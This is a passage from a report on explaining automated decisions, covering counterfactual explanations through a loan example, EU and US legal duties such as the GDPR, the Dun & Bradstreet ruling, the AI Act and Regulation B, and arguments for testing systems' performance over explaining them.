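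The refused loan shows how each of these could happen. If the credit bureau recorded a late payment that never occurred, the applicant needs a right to see and correct her file, and an explanation may add nothing. If the lender uses a large neural network, the lender may have no true explanation to give. If the worry is discrimination, an audit of thousands of decisions will reveal more than a letter to each applicant explaining her refusal. Karlan and Kugelberg also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation.

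That last step can be challenged. Many legal protections exist for rare cases, and an applicant cannot tell in advance whether hers is one of them. Buijsman also points out that corrected data and good error rates do not address the complaint of someone who accepts the facts but disputes the reasoning. Suppose the applicant did miss two payments, but she was in hospital at the time. She needs to know that the missed payments counted in the decision before she can argue that the lender should disregard them.

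Cordasco and Véliz, in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026), raise a different objection that challenges the core of Vredenburgh's argument. They argue that explanations help people defend their interests only if they are true and can be independently checked. But in some decisions nobody can list the criteria in advance, and requiring checkable reasons makes the decisions worse. A panel choosing a research director, for example, might fall back on counting publications. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may require full explanations in particular settings. Their objection is persuasive for a job like this one, but much less so for a welfare benefit whose conditions the law spells out.

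Some critics think the search for explanations is a distraction. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, warn of a "transparency fallacy" and see more promise in other tools, such as assessing a system's likely impact and designing for privacy from the start. Others say accuracy matters more, since a patient may prefer a treatment nobody understands if it works better. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual because trials can measure whether a treatment works, and patients usually have reason to trust that their doctor shares their goals. Neither is true of bail, where nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

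Institutions can sometimes avoid having to explain a model's decisions by changing what the model does. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose software pays clear claims automatically and sends all the others to employees, who decide them without its help. Every refusal then comes from a person who can explain it. The insurer still has to pay those employees, and this arrangement would save little in a field where most applications fail.

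The critics seem right that no single argument supports explanations for every automated decision. The case for an explanation is strongest when people cannot avoid the institution, the decision seriously affects them, and they could act on the explanation.

### "Why this rather than that?"

An explanation can be short and still be useful to people. Tim Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) drew on philosophy and psychology to describe how people ordinarily explain things to each other. Their explanations are contrastive (they answer "why this rather than that?") and selective (they give one or two causes out of many). Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter argued in 2019 that most technical methods instead produce a simplified model of the system, which suits an engineer better than a member of the public.

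The same refusal can have different correct explanations, depending on which case it is contrasted with. Suppose our loan applicant, who has two late payments and a debt ratio of 42 per cent, asks why the lender refused her and accepted her neighbour. If the neighbour also has two late payments but a debt ratio of 35 per cent, the answer is her debt. If the neighbour has a debt ratio of 45 per cent but no late payments, the answer is her late payments.

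### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a contrastive explanation that a computer can generate. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because he earns £30,000, and would have approved it if he earned £45,000. The explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. Wachter and her colleagues would offer them for favourable decisions too, whether or not a human took part in the decision.

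To find a counterfactual, a program searches for a hypothetical file that is as close as possible to the real one but gets the desired result. It minimises this quantity:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real file, x′ is a hypothetical one, f(x′) is the model's output for it, and y′ is the output she wants. The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the second is the distance between the two files. To calculate the distance, the program divides the change in each feature by the amount that feature typically varies among people in the data (the median absolute deviation) and adds up the results. The program raises λ, the weight of the penalty, until the model's output for the best hypothetical file is close enough to the desired output.

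On the loan card, the applicant scores 4 and needs a 2. Suppose that debt ratios typically vary by 8 percentage points among the lender's customers, and late payments by 1. With λ set to 1, her options look like this:

| Hypothetical file | Score | Penalty | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Debt ratio of 40 per cent | 2 | 0 | 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One late payment | 2 | 0 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 1 |
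| Both changes | 0 | 4 | 1.25 | 5.25 |

The program reports the debt ratio. Making both changes does badly because the formula penalises scores above its target of 2. If λ were only 0.01, leaving the file unchanged would have the lowest total, 0.04, so the program has to raise λ.

The applicant now knows that a debt ratio of 40 per cent would have got her the loan, but she doesn't know that her late payments counted just as heavily, that time in the job matters, or why the lender chose these rules. Wachter and colleagues see advantages in this, because the lender keeps its trade secrets and the applicant doesn't have to make sense of a model that may contain millions of variables.

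Even a true counterfactual is easy to misread as the only way to change a decision. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes changes that are sufficient to alter a decision from those that are necessary, and finds that nearly all existing methods give sufficient ones for individual cases. For our applicant, lowering her debt is sufficient but not necessary, because one fewer late payment would also change the decision.

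### Who chooses which change to report

Someone therefore has to decide which change the applicant hears about. The formula doesn't settle this, because its result depends on the lender's other customers. If their debt ratios typically varied by only 1 point, the distance for the debt ratio would be 2 and the program would report the late payment instead, even though nothing about the applicant had changed. If more than half of the customers had no late payments, the typical variation in late payments would be zero. The program could not divide by zero, so a developer would have to pick another scale.

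Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that such choices are unavoidable. How much a feature varies in the data is a poor guide to how hard it is for a person to change. Our applicant cannot undo a late payment, but if the older one is nine months old, she can wait three months until it drops out of the past year. Waiting may be much easier than paying off debt, but it doesn't help if she needs the money now.

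The method also assumes that one feature can change while everything else stays the same. Suppose the applicant pays $840 a month on her debts out of an income of $2,000. If she earned $2,100, her debt ratio would be exactly 40 per cent and would no longer count against her. A raise to that amount from her current employer would get her the loan. But if she changes jobs to earn it, she will have been in her job for less than two years, which adds 1 point. Her score will be 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, and the lender will refuse her again.

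Barocas and colleagues point out other assumptions. Advice that helps someone get a loan may be bad for the rest of her life, for instance if she empties her savings to pay off a debt. People also tend to assume that if a $5,000 raise is enough, an $8,000 raise must be too, but this is not guaranteed with some complex models.

A lender could give better advice if it knew more about an applicant's life, but finding out would intrude on her privacy. It could also choose advice that serves its own interests, such as moving her debts to one of its own products. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, which would leave more of the choice to her. Barocas and colleagues reply that enough counterfactuals would reveal the model, and that firms that want to protect it would be unlikely to cooperate.

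The power to choose the advice is more troubling when the state holds it. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency whose algorithm tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as move house or get mental health treatment. This would give the parents a way to keep their child, but they would have little choice except to obey and couldn't judge whether the demand made sense. She concludes that counterfactuals can make people more able to reach their goals while also increasing the state's power over them.

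### Recourse, and why good advice can fail

The main attraction of counterfactuals is recourse, the chance of a better decision next time. Pamuk reports an argument by Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano that people need recourse to make long-term plans, because a refusal they cannot reverse may disrupt much more than the purchase they had in mind. But a counterfactual describes only the model that made the decision, and the lender may be using a different model when applicants act on it months later.

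Suppose our applicant spends two months paying down her debt to 40 per cent of her income, as the lender suggested. Meanwhile the lender retrains the model on newer records. Two late payments now add 3 points, so the lender refuses her again.

Following advice can also change the score without changing what the score is meant to measure. The applicant might borrow from her brother to pay off a credit card. Her official debt ratio falls, but she owes as much as before and may be no more likely to repay the bank. If many people did this, the debt ratio would become a worse guide to who repays, and the lender would have reason to retrain the model again. This is partly why Vredenburgh prefers to tell people what generally causes the real outcome, which encourages them to become better borrowers and not just look like them. But finding out what causes people to repay takes social research, while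 a program can produce a counterfactual from the model alone.

A lender could promise to honour its advice for a year, even if its model changed in the meantime. That would protect applicants who acted in good faith. It would also oblige the lender to accept people whom the newer model rates as bad risks, including those who had hidden their debts rather than repaid them.

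## What the law requires institutions to explain

Several laws already require institutions to provide explanations, although philosophers disagree about whether institutions owe people any. The laws differ a good deal in who gets the explanation and what it must contain.

### Did European law contain a right to explanation?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An institution may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. An institution that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also require institutions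 to tell people about these automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A right to an explanation of a decision appears only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, and not in any of these articles. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves.

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to have a particular decision explained. Legislators had considered putting such a right in the binding text but left it in the preamble. Under Articles 13 and 14, institutions generally give the required information before they have decided anything, so it can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they read it the same way. On this reading, a lender could comply by telling every applicant that it scores late payments, debts and time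 in the job.

The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training. It also has to help her use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. An applicant who knows only how the system works in general can't say what went wrong in her case. They concluded that the articles amounted to a right to explanation, whether or not the legislators had used that name.

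Many scholars doubted that such a right would achieve much in any case. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the word "solely" leaves many automated decisions outside the rules. A company might escape them by having an employee approve every score. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2017 guidelines, which require more than a token review.

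In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union closed another gap. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. When a refused applicant asked how it had scored her, the agency withheld the details as trade secrets and added that the lenders made the decisions. Accepting this argument would have left the duty to explain with the lender, when only the agency could explain the score. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) points out that this brought credit agencies within Article 22.

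### The ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had found that she could not be trusted to pay.

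CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency appealed, claiming a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency had told CK little more than that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

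The judgment was final, but CK still got nothing. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already done enough, although it had supplied no new information. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
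- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after it scored her. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

The Court began with the wording, which differs between languages. The Dutch version of "meaningful" suggests that the information must be useful and the Spanish version that it must be important, while the Czech and Polish versions of "logic" can be translated as "procedure" and "principles". The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the right. People cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it, so Article 15 gives them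 "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result, as Selbst and Powles had essentially argued.

The explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The duty to explain applies even when the system is complex. The Court suggested that telling CK how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does, might be sufficiently transparent. It also held that the agency must account for the difference between the favourable result it had reported to her and the one that led to the refusal.

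The words "actually applied" limit how institutions can explain black boxes. The ruling leaves much less room than Vredenburgh would for simplified rules that are only roughly true, because an account that misdescribes how the agency reached the score does not describe the procedure it applied. In this report's terms, the Court requires explanations to be faithful, but it did not say how to test whether they are.

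This requirement is in some tension with the suggestion about counterfactuals. As the loan card showed, a counterfactual can be true and still leave out factors that counted just as much, so it reveals little about a lender's principles. The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether such a statement is enough. The press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes a broader duty than the corresponding paragraph of the judgment, under which people must be able to understand which of their data the agency used "and how". The release is not binding, but a person who knows only which data an agency used would have little to contest.

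A lender using the loan card could probably comply by sending the applicant the card and her recorded data, because a sum of three items is concise and most people can follow it. A lender whose model uses several hundred features has a harder task. The ruling therefore makes simple models more convenient but does not require them.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. An institution that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

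This is a sensible answer to secrecy, the first of Burrell's three sources of opacity. The agency can no longer judge its own claim to secrecy, and an official can compare the explanation with the real formula. It helps much less with complexity, since a judge may understand a large neural network no better than CK does.

Enforcement can also be slow. CK had a final judgment in 2019, and more than five years later the Court of Justice was still explaining what it meant. Enforcement may now be faster. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the Court of Justice's new guidance in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

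### The fine on Uber

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. This is the largest penalty for automated decisions so far. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were closed. The authority found that Uber broke the ban in Article 22 and failed to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions, as Article 13 requires.

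The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group filed a collective complaint with France's privacy regulator, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The complaint represented more than 170 drivers. The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (August 2026). Uber says its policies include human review. It has appealed, and no court has yet issued a final ruling.

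The fine gives companies a strong reason to tell people about automated decisions and to put a human in charge of those decisions. It gives little guidance on how good an explanation has to be, because the main complaint was that machines alone had cut off people's income.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, hiring, education, public benefits, policing and the courts. Three of the Act's articles are meant to help people understand these systems, and each serves a different group.

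Article 13 requires the developer to make a system transparent enough for the institution that buys it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. Under Article 14, the staff who supervise the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. A radiologist or loan officer could have this kind of understanding without knowing how the model computes its output.

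Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an institution bases the decision on output from a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so Article 86 covers a case that Article 22 of the GDPR misses, in which an official considers a score and then decides for herself. Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that legislators added Article 86 late, so many papers on explainability overlook it.

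The right does not cover AI used in critical infrastructure, or AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which include Articles 13 and 14. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

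The Omnibus neither amends nor postpones Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The parts of the Act that were not postponed became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, so Article 86 appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A company could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet.

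The company could also argue that the Act does not cover its system because the system predates the rules. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already in use before the Chapter III rules start is subject to the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts a lender from Article 86 for as long as it keeps using an old model essentially unchanged. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until a court decides otherwise, a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

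### Consumer credit in Europe

Borrowers have a more specific right under Article 18 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026 through each country's own laws. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, she can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

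The word "involves" makes this right broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, since a lender can't avoid it by having a person sign off on the decision. But it is also narrower, because the Directive does not cover mortgages. Górski argues that the Directive displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for credit scoring. That seems right where the two overlap, but mortgage applicants may still need to rely on Article 86.

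The Directive also restricts what information lenders may use. They must assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other economic circumstances, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. A regulator could therefore object to a meaningless input such as "behavioural index 17", even if the lender explains how it used that input.

Górski thinks that technical explanations will often fail borrowers. In his example, a borrower is told that being 55 contributed 40 per cent towards her rejection. This may describe the model accurately, but she still would not know whether the lender was allowed to count her age. He would therefore read the right to explanation as including a legal justification. This goes further than the wording of Article 18, which requires an explanation of the logic and effects of the processing. The borrower's right to a review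 gives his reading some support, since a lender that reviews a decision has to consider whether it was justified.

### Reason codes in the United States

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, and they must be the main ones behind the refusal. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. These rules apply whether a person or a program made the decision.

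The industry calls the resulting short phrases reason codes. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, even if it is unclear how those factors relate to repayment. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the letter can list "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short.

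A scoring model may count dozens of factors against an applicant, so the lender needs a way to choose the principal ones. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average and report the factors on which she scored furthest below that average. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

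The two methods can give different answers. The refused applicant has 2 points against her for late payments and 2 for debt. Suppose that, of the people who only just passed with 2 points, 30 per cent got them for late payments and 70 per cent for debt. Their averages are 0.6 and 1.4, so she is worse than them by 1.4 points on late payments and 0.6 on debt, and late payments come first. Suppose also that 40 per cent of all applicants have late payments and 20 per cent have high debts. Their averages are 0.8 and 0.4, so she is worse than them by 1.2 points on late payments and 1.6 on debt, and debt comes first. With only two factors against her, the letter can list both. With several hundred features and room for four reasons, the choice of method may determine which reasons she is given.

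These methods suit a scorecard, in which each factor has its own points. In a black box, the effect of one feature can depend on many others, so there may be no separate scores to compare. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders in Circular 2022-03 that they may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of those explanations. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau told lenders not to pick a reason from its sample form if that reason did not reflect their actual one.

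The bureau can withdraw or rewrite these circulars without changing the law, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. Without the circulars, a lender that cannot find out why its model refused someone would still have trouble complying, because the Act itself requires specific reasons. The circulars mainly make it harder for the lender to argue that its model was too complicated to explain.

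Regulation B requires less than the European rules, but the applicant learns of her right from the refusal letter, whereas CK had to make a request and then fight over it for years. The letter is less useful for recourse. A reason such as "debt ratio" identifies the factor she needs to work on, but the lender need not tell her that a ratio of 40 per cent would have been enough.

### California, Colorado and elsewhere

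California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making in 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, education, health care and lending. People can ask what the business used the system for, how the system processed their information to produce an output, and how the business used that output in their case. In many cases they can also opt out beforehand. The business may leave out trade secrets, and the rules have no equivalent of the European procedure for sending a disputed secret to a regulator or court. The state's privacy law also exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial law, so many loan applicants will still depend on reason codes.

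Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024. An institution that used a high-risk AI system to make an unfavourable decision would have to state the principal reasons, how much and in what way the system contributed, and what kinds of data it used. The person affected could correct errors and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The law combined an American statement of reasons with something like Article 86. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 after businesses objected. They have reopened the debate so often that the 2024 text is more useful as an example of what a state might require than as a guide to what institutions in Colorado must do.

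Australia has chosen a lighter duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and what kinds of personal information the programs use. These statements tell a refused applicant nothing about her own case. Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. Rijo notes that since February 2026 it has generally allowed significant automated decisions as long as institutions provide safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data.

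### Which kinds of understanding the laws require

| Law | Who must understand | What they must be able to understand | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Person affected by a solely automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Institution and supervising staff | What the output means, how reliable it is, and when to override it | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
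| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected, even if a human decided | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper, but doubtful before December 2027 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Consumer applying for credit | The logic, risks and effects of the automated assessment | 20 November 2026 |
| Regulation B (US) | Refused credit applicant | The specific principal reasons | 1970s |
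| California's rules | Person affected by a significant decision | How the system processed her information and how the business used the output | 1 January 2027 |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Public | The kinds of decisions and information involved | 10 December 2026 |

None of these laws requires a simulatable model. Nor does any of them adopt Rudin's proposal that companies should have to show that no interpretable model performs as well. A lender that can explain the results may use a black box even if a three-line card would be just as accurate.

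None of these rules requires scientific knowledge of a neural network's internal workings either. The closest they come is to give regulators powers of inspection. Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can order companies it supervises to provide access to their AI systems and explain them, and data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work. But officials can obtain only what a company has. If its engineers do not know how the network reaches its outputs, the company can hand over the code, the network's parameters and the test results, but it cannot explain the outputs.

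The laws could still exclude some black boxes indirectly. The GDPR requires an account of the procedure actually applied, and US law requires the real principal reasons for a decision. If no method can faithfully explain a particular model's decisions, an institution cannot lawfully use that model for decisions these rules cover. How much the law restricts black boxes therefore depends on which models can be faithfully explained, a technical question that neither the judges nor the legislators answered.

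## The case for proof of performance over explanation

Advocates of testing would require an institution to prove that its system is accurate, safe and fair in the setting where it will be used. If the institution can prove this, they don't think the system should be forbidden just because nobody can explain how it works.

### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London based a well-known version of this argument on medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. The case for using such drugs is that patients who take them do better.

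Plausible mechanisms have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. When researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, they stopped the trial early because more of these people developed cancer and died than in the comparison group.

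London therefore thinks patients are safer with an accurate model that nobody understands than with a less accurate one that doctors can follow. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless they bring other benefits that make up for the missed diagnoses. His argument applies only where knowledge of causes is poor. Structural engineers can explain a bridge using well-tested models of load and stress, and London thinks it is reasonable to expect them to.

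Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, takes a similar view in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). He describes a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from visits by a priest. The visits don't cause the deaths, but a doctor who only needs to know when to call the family can use the prediction if it is usually right. Yet Shah thinks the law should require a causal explanation when a system automatically denies someone bail, a loan, housing or a job interview. He considers testing sufficient in medicine largely because models there rarely make the decision by themselves.

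### Other ways to the same ends

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, in medicine or elsewhere. She also argues that people usually want it as a means to other ends, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. If they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem, they may overlook other ways of achieving those ends. According to Buijsman, she thinks that a model's reliability can justify believing its outputs, and that comparing results across groups can reveal discrimination. When a person and a model disagree, she thinks it may be enough to know which features the model considered.

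*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors what they want when treating an individual patient. A heat map can mark the part of an X-ray that most affected a model's output, but the doctor still has to guess what the model detected there. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough testing, inside and outside the hospital that supplied the training data, as a more direct way to achieve safety and fairness.

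*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) provides the philosophical basis for trusting a tested black box. Durán and Jongsma point out that a program built to explain a black box may itself be opaque, in which case users have to trust a second program they can't check. They propose instead that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them. For example, hospital staff may believe a recommended dose of chemotherapy because the system that calculated it is usually right. Evidence of reliability includes comparisons of the outputs with known answers and real measurements, checks that the results don't depend on arbitrary features of the model, the system's past record, and expert judgement.

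However, Durán and Jongsma do not think reliability alone justifies acting on a result. Suppose a system correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both would be trying to keep the baby safe, and a more accurate forecast would not settle their disagreement. Similarly, a lender with a reliable forecast that an applicant has a 12 per cent chance of defaulting must still decide how much risk to accept.

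### What proof would consist of

The lender that replaced its scorecard with a black box would first have to test the model on its own recent applicants, none of whom were in the training data. The developer's results from elsewhere would not be enough, because reliability varies from place to place. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments and was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

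The lender would also need separate results for each group of applicants. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, notes that a program for detecting skin cancer did better than dermatologists overall but performed poorly on dark skin. If the true error rate is about 5 per cent, the lender needs roughly 1,825 cases from each group to measure it to within one percentage point. For a group that makes up 4 per cent of applicants, the lender would have to collect about 45,600 applications.

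Next, the model's stated uncertainty should be calibrated, meaning that about 20 in every 100 people given a 20 per cent risk of default do default. This too needs checking by group. Suppose 50 people from group A and 50 from group B receive that score. If 5 people in group A and 15 in group B default, the score is right on average, but the true risk is 10 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B.

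Finally, the lender would have to test what happens when people use the model, ideally in a randomised trial. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) show why in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Their model analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and recognised 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5 per cent for the dispatchers. The trial randomised whether dispatchers saw the model's alerts. Among 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the model had flagged, dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent when they saw the alert and 90.5 per cent when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

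The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Still, the dispatchers using the model clearly did not gain the full benefit of its greater accuracy. More than four in five of its alerts were false, which may be one reason dispatchers ignored some of the correct ones. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) make a related argument against London in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. They think preferring the most accurate black box may itself be a "lethal prejudice", to use his phrase, because the benefits of a system depend on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs.

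### A standard that institutions could report

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard based on this approach, called Verification Coverage. The fallacy is to treat insight into a model's internal workings as the deciding condition for using it. The paper calls for regulators to approve each use of a model separately, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. It cites an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one that was beyond the AI's abilities.

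The standard has six components. The table applies them to the lender's black box.

| Component | What the lender would have to show |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | It uses the model mainly for the kinds of loan for which it was approved |
| Verifier strength | Somebody can check whether the outputs are right |
| Monitoring | A statistically sound plan will detect errors and changes in performance |
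| Accountability | A named party is responsible for this use of the model |
| Contestability | Applicants can obtain reasons and appeal, and the lender records how long appeals take and how they end |
| Revocation | The lender has decided in advance what would make it withdraw the model, and who would do so |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores:

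VC(d) = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

Here d is a particular use of a model, and v₁ to v₆ are its scores. If the lender has everything except a monitoring plan, its average score is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83, but its lowest score is 0, so the regulator would withhold approval. Even a result of 1 would only allow the regulator to consider the system, because someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

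Few existing systems would pass. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that only 62 had documents that included a prospective study to monitor the device after its release. As an illustration, they also rated the rules in five fields and found each weak on at least one component. Medicine and credit were weakest on monitoring, while criminal justice was weak on four of the six components.

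The rule that the weakest component decides is useful because a company can't make up for a missing appeals process with better test results. But a yes-or-no score for verifier strength doesn't specify what error rate is low enough. The standard also still requires some explanation, since contestability requires that people can obtain reasons. Konrad and colleagues reject explanation of a model's internal workings as a general condition for using it, but they would still give a refused applicant reasons that the applicant could dispute.

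### One decision among many

Good average results do not show that an institution decided a particular case correctly. Suppose 100 of a lender's 1,000 applicants would default and 900 would repay, and its model classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. If the lender follows the model, it refuses 95 applicants who would default and 45 who would repay. The model is 95 per cent accurate, but 45 of the 140 refusals, nearly a third, are mistakes.

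Robbins imagines the world's best heart surgeon leaving a sponge inside a patient. Nobody would accept the surgeon's record as a reason to leave it there. Similarly, a refused applicant whose file contains an error needs someone to examine that file, however well the model does on average.

Defenders of testing can reply that no procedure is always right. Buijsman relates their view to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, under which a procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough. Rawls's usual example is a criminal trial. This reply has some force, but courts also give reasons and allow appeals, partly because some verdicts will be wrong.

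### Conditions that change after the test

A test measures performance on past cases, and conditions may change. A model that forecasts defaults well while jobs are plentiful may do badly in a recession. Monitoring can detect this, but only once the outcomes are known. If it takes two years to find out who defaults and a lender retrains its model every year, the lender will replace each model before it can fully judge how well that model worked. Medical monitoring can be much faster when doctors confirm a diagnosis within days.

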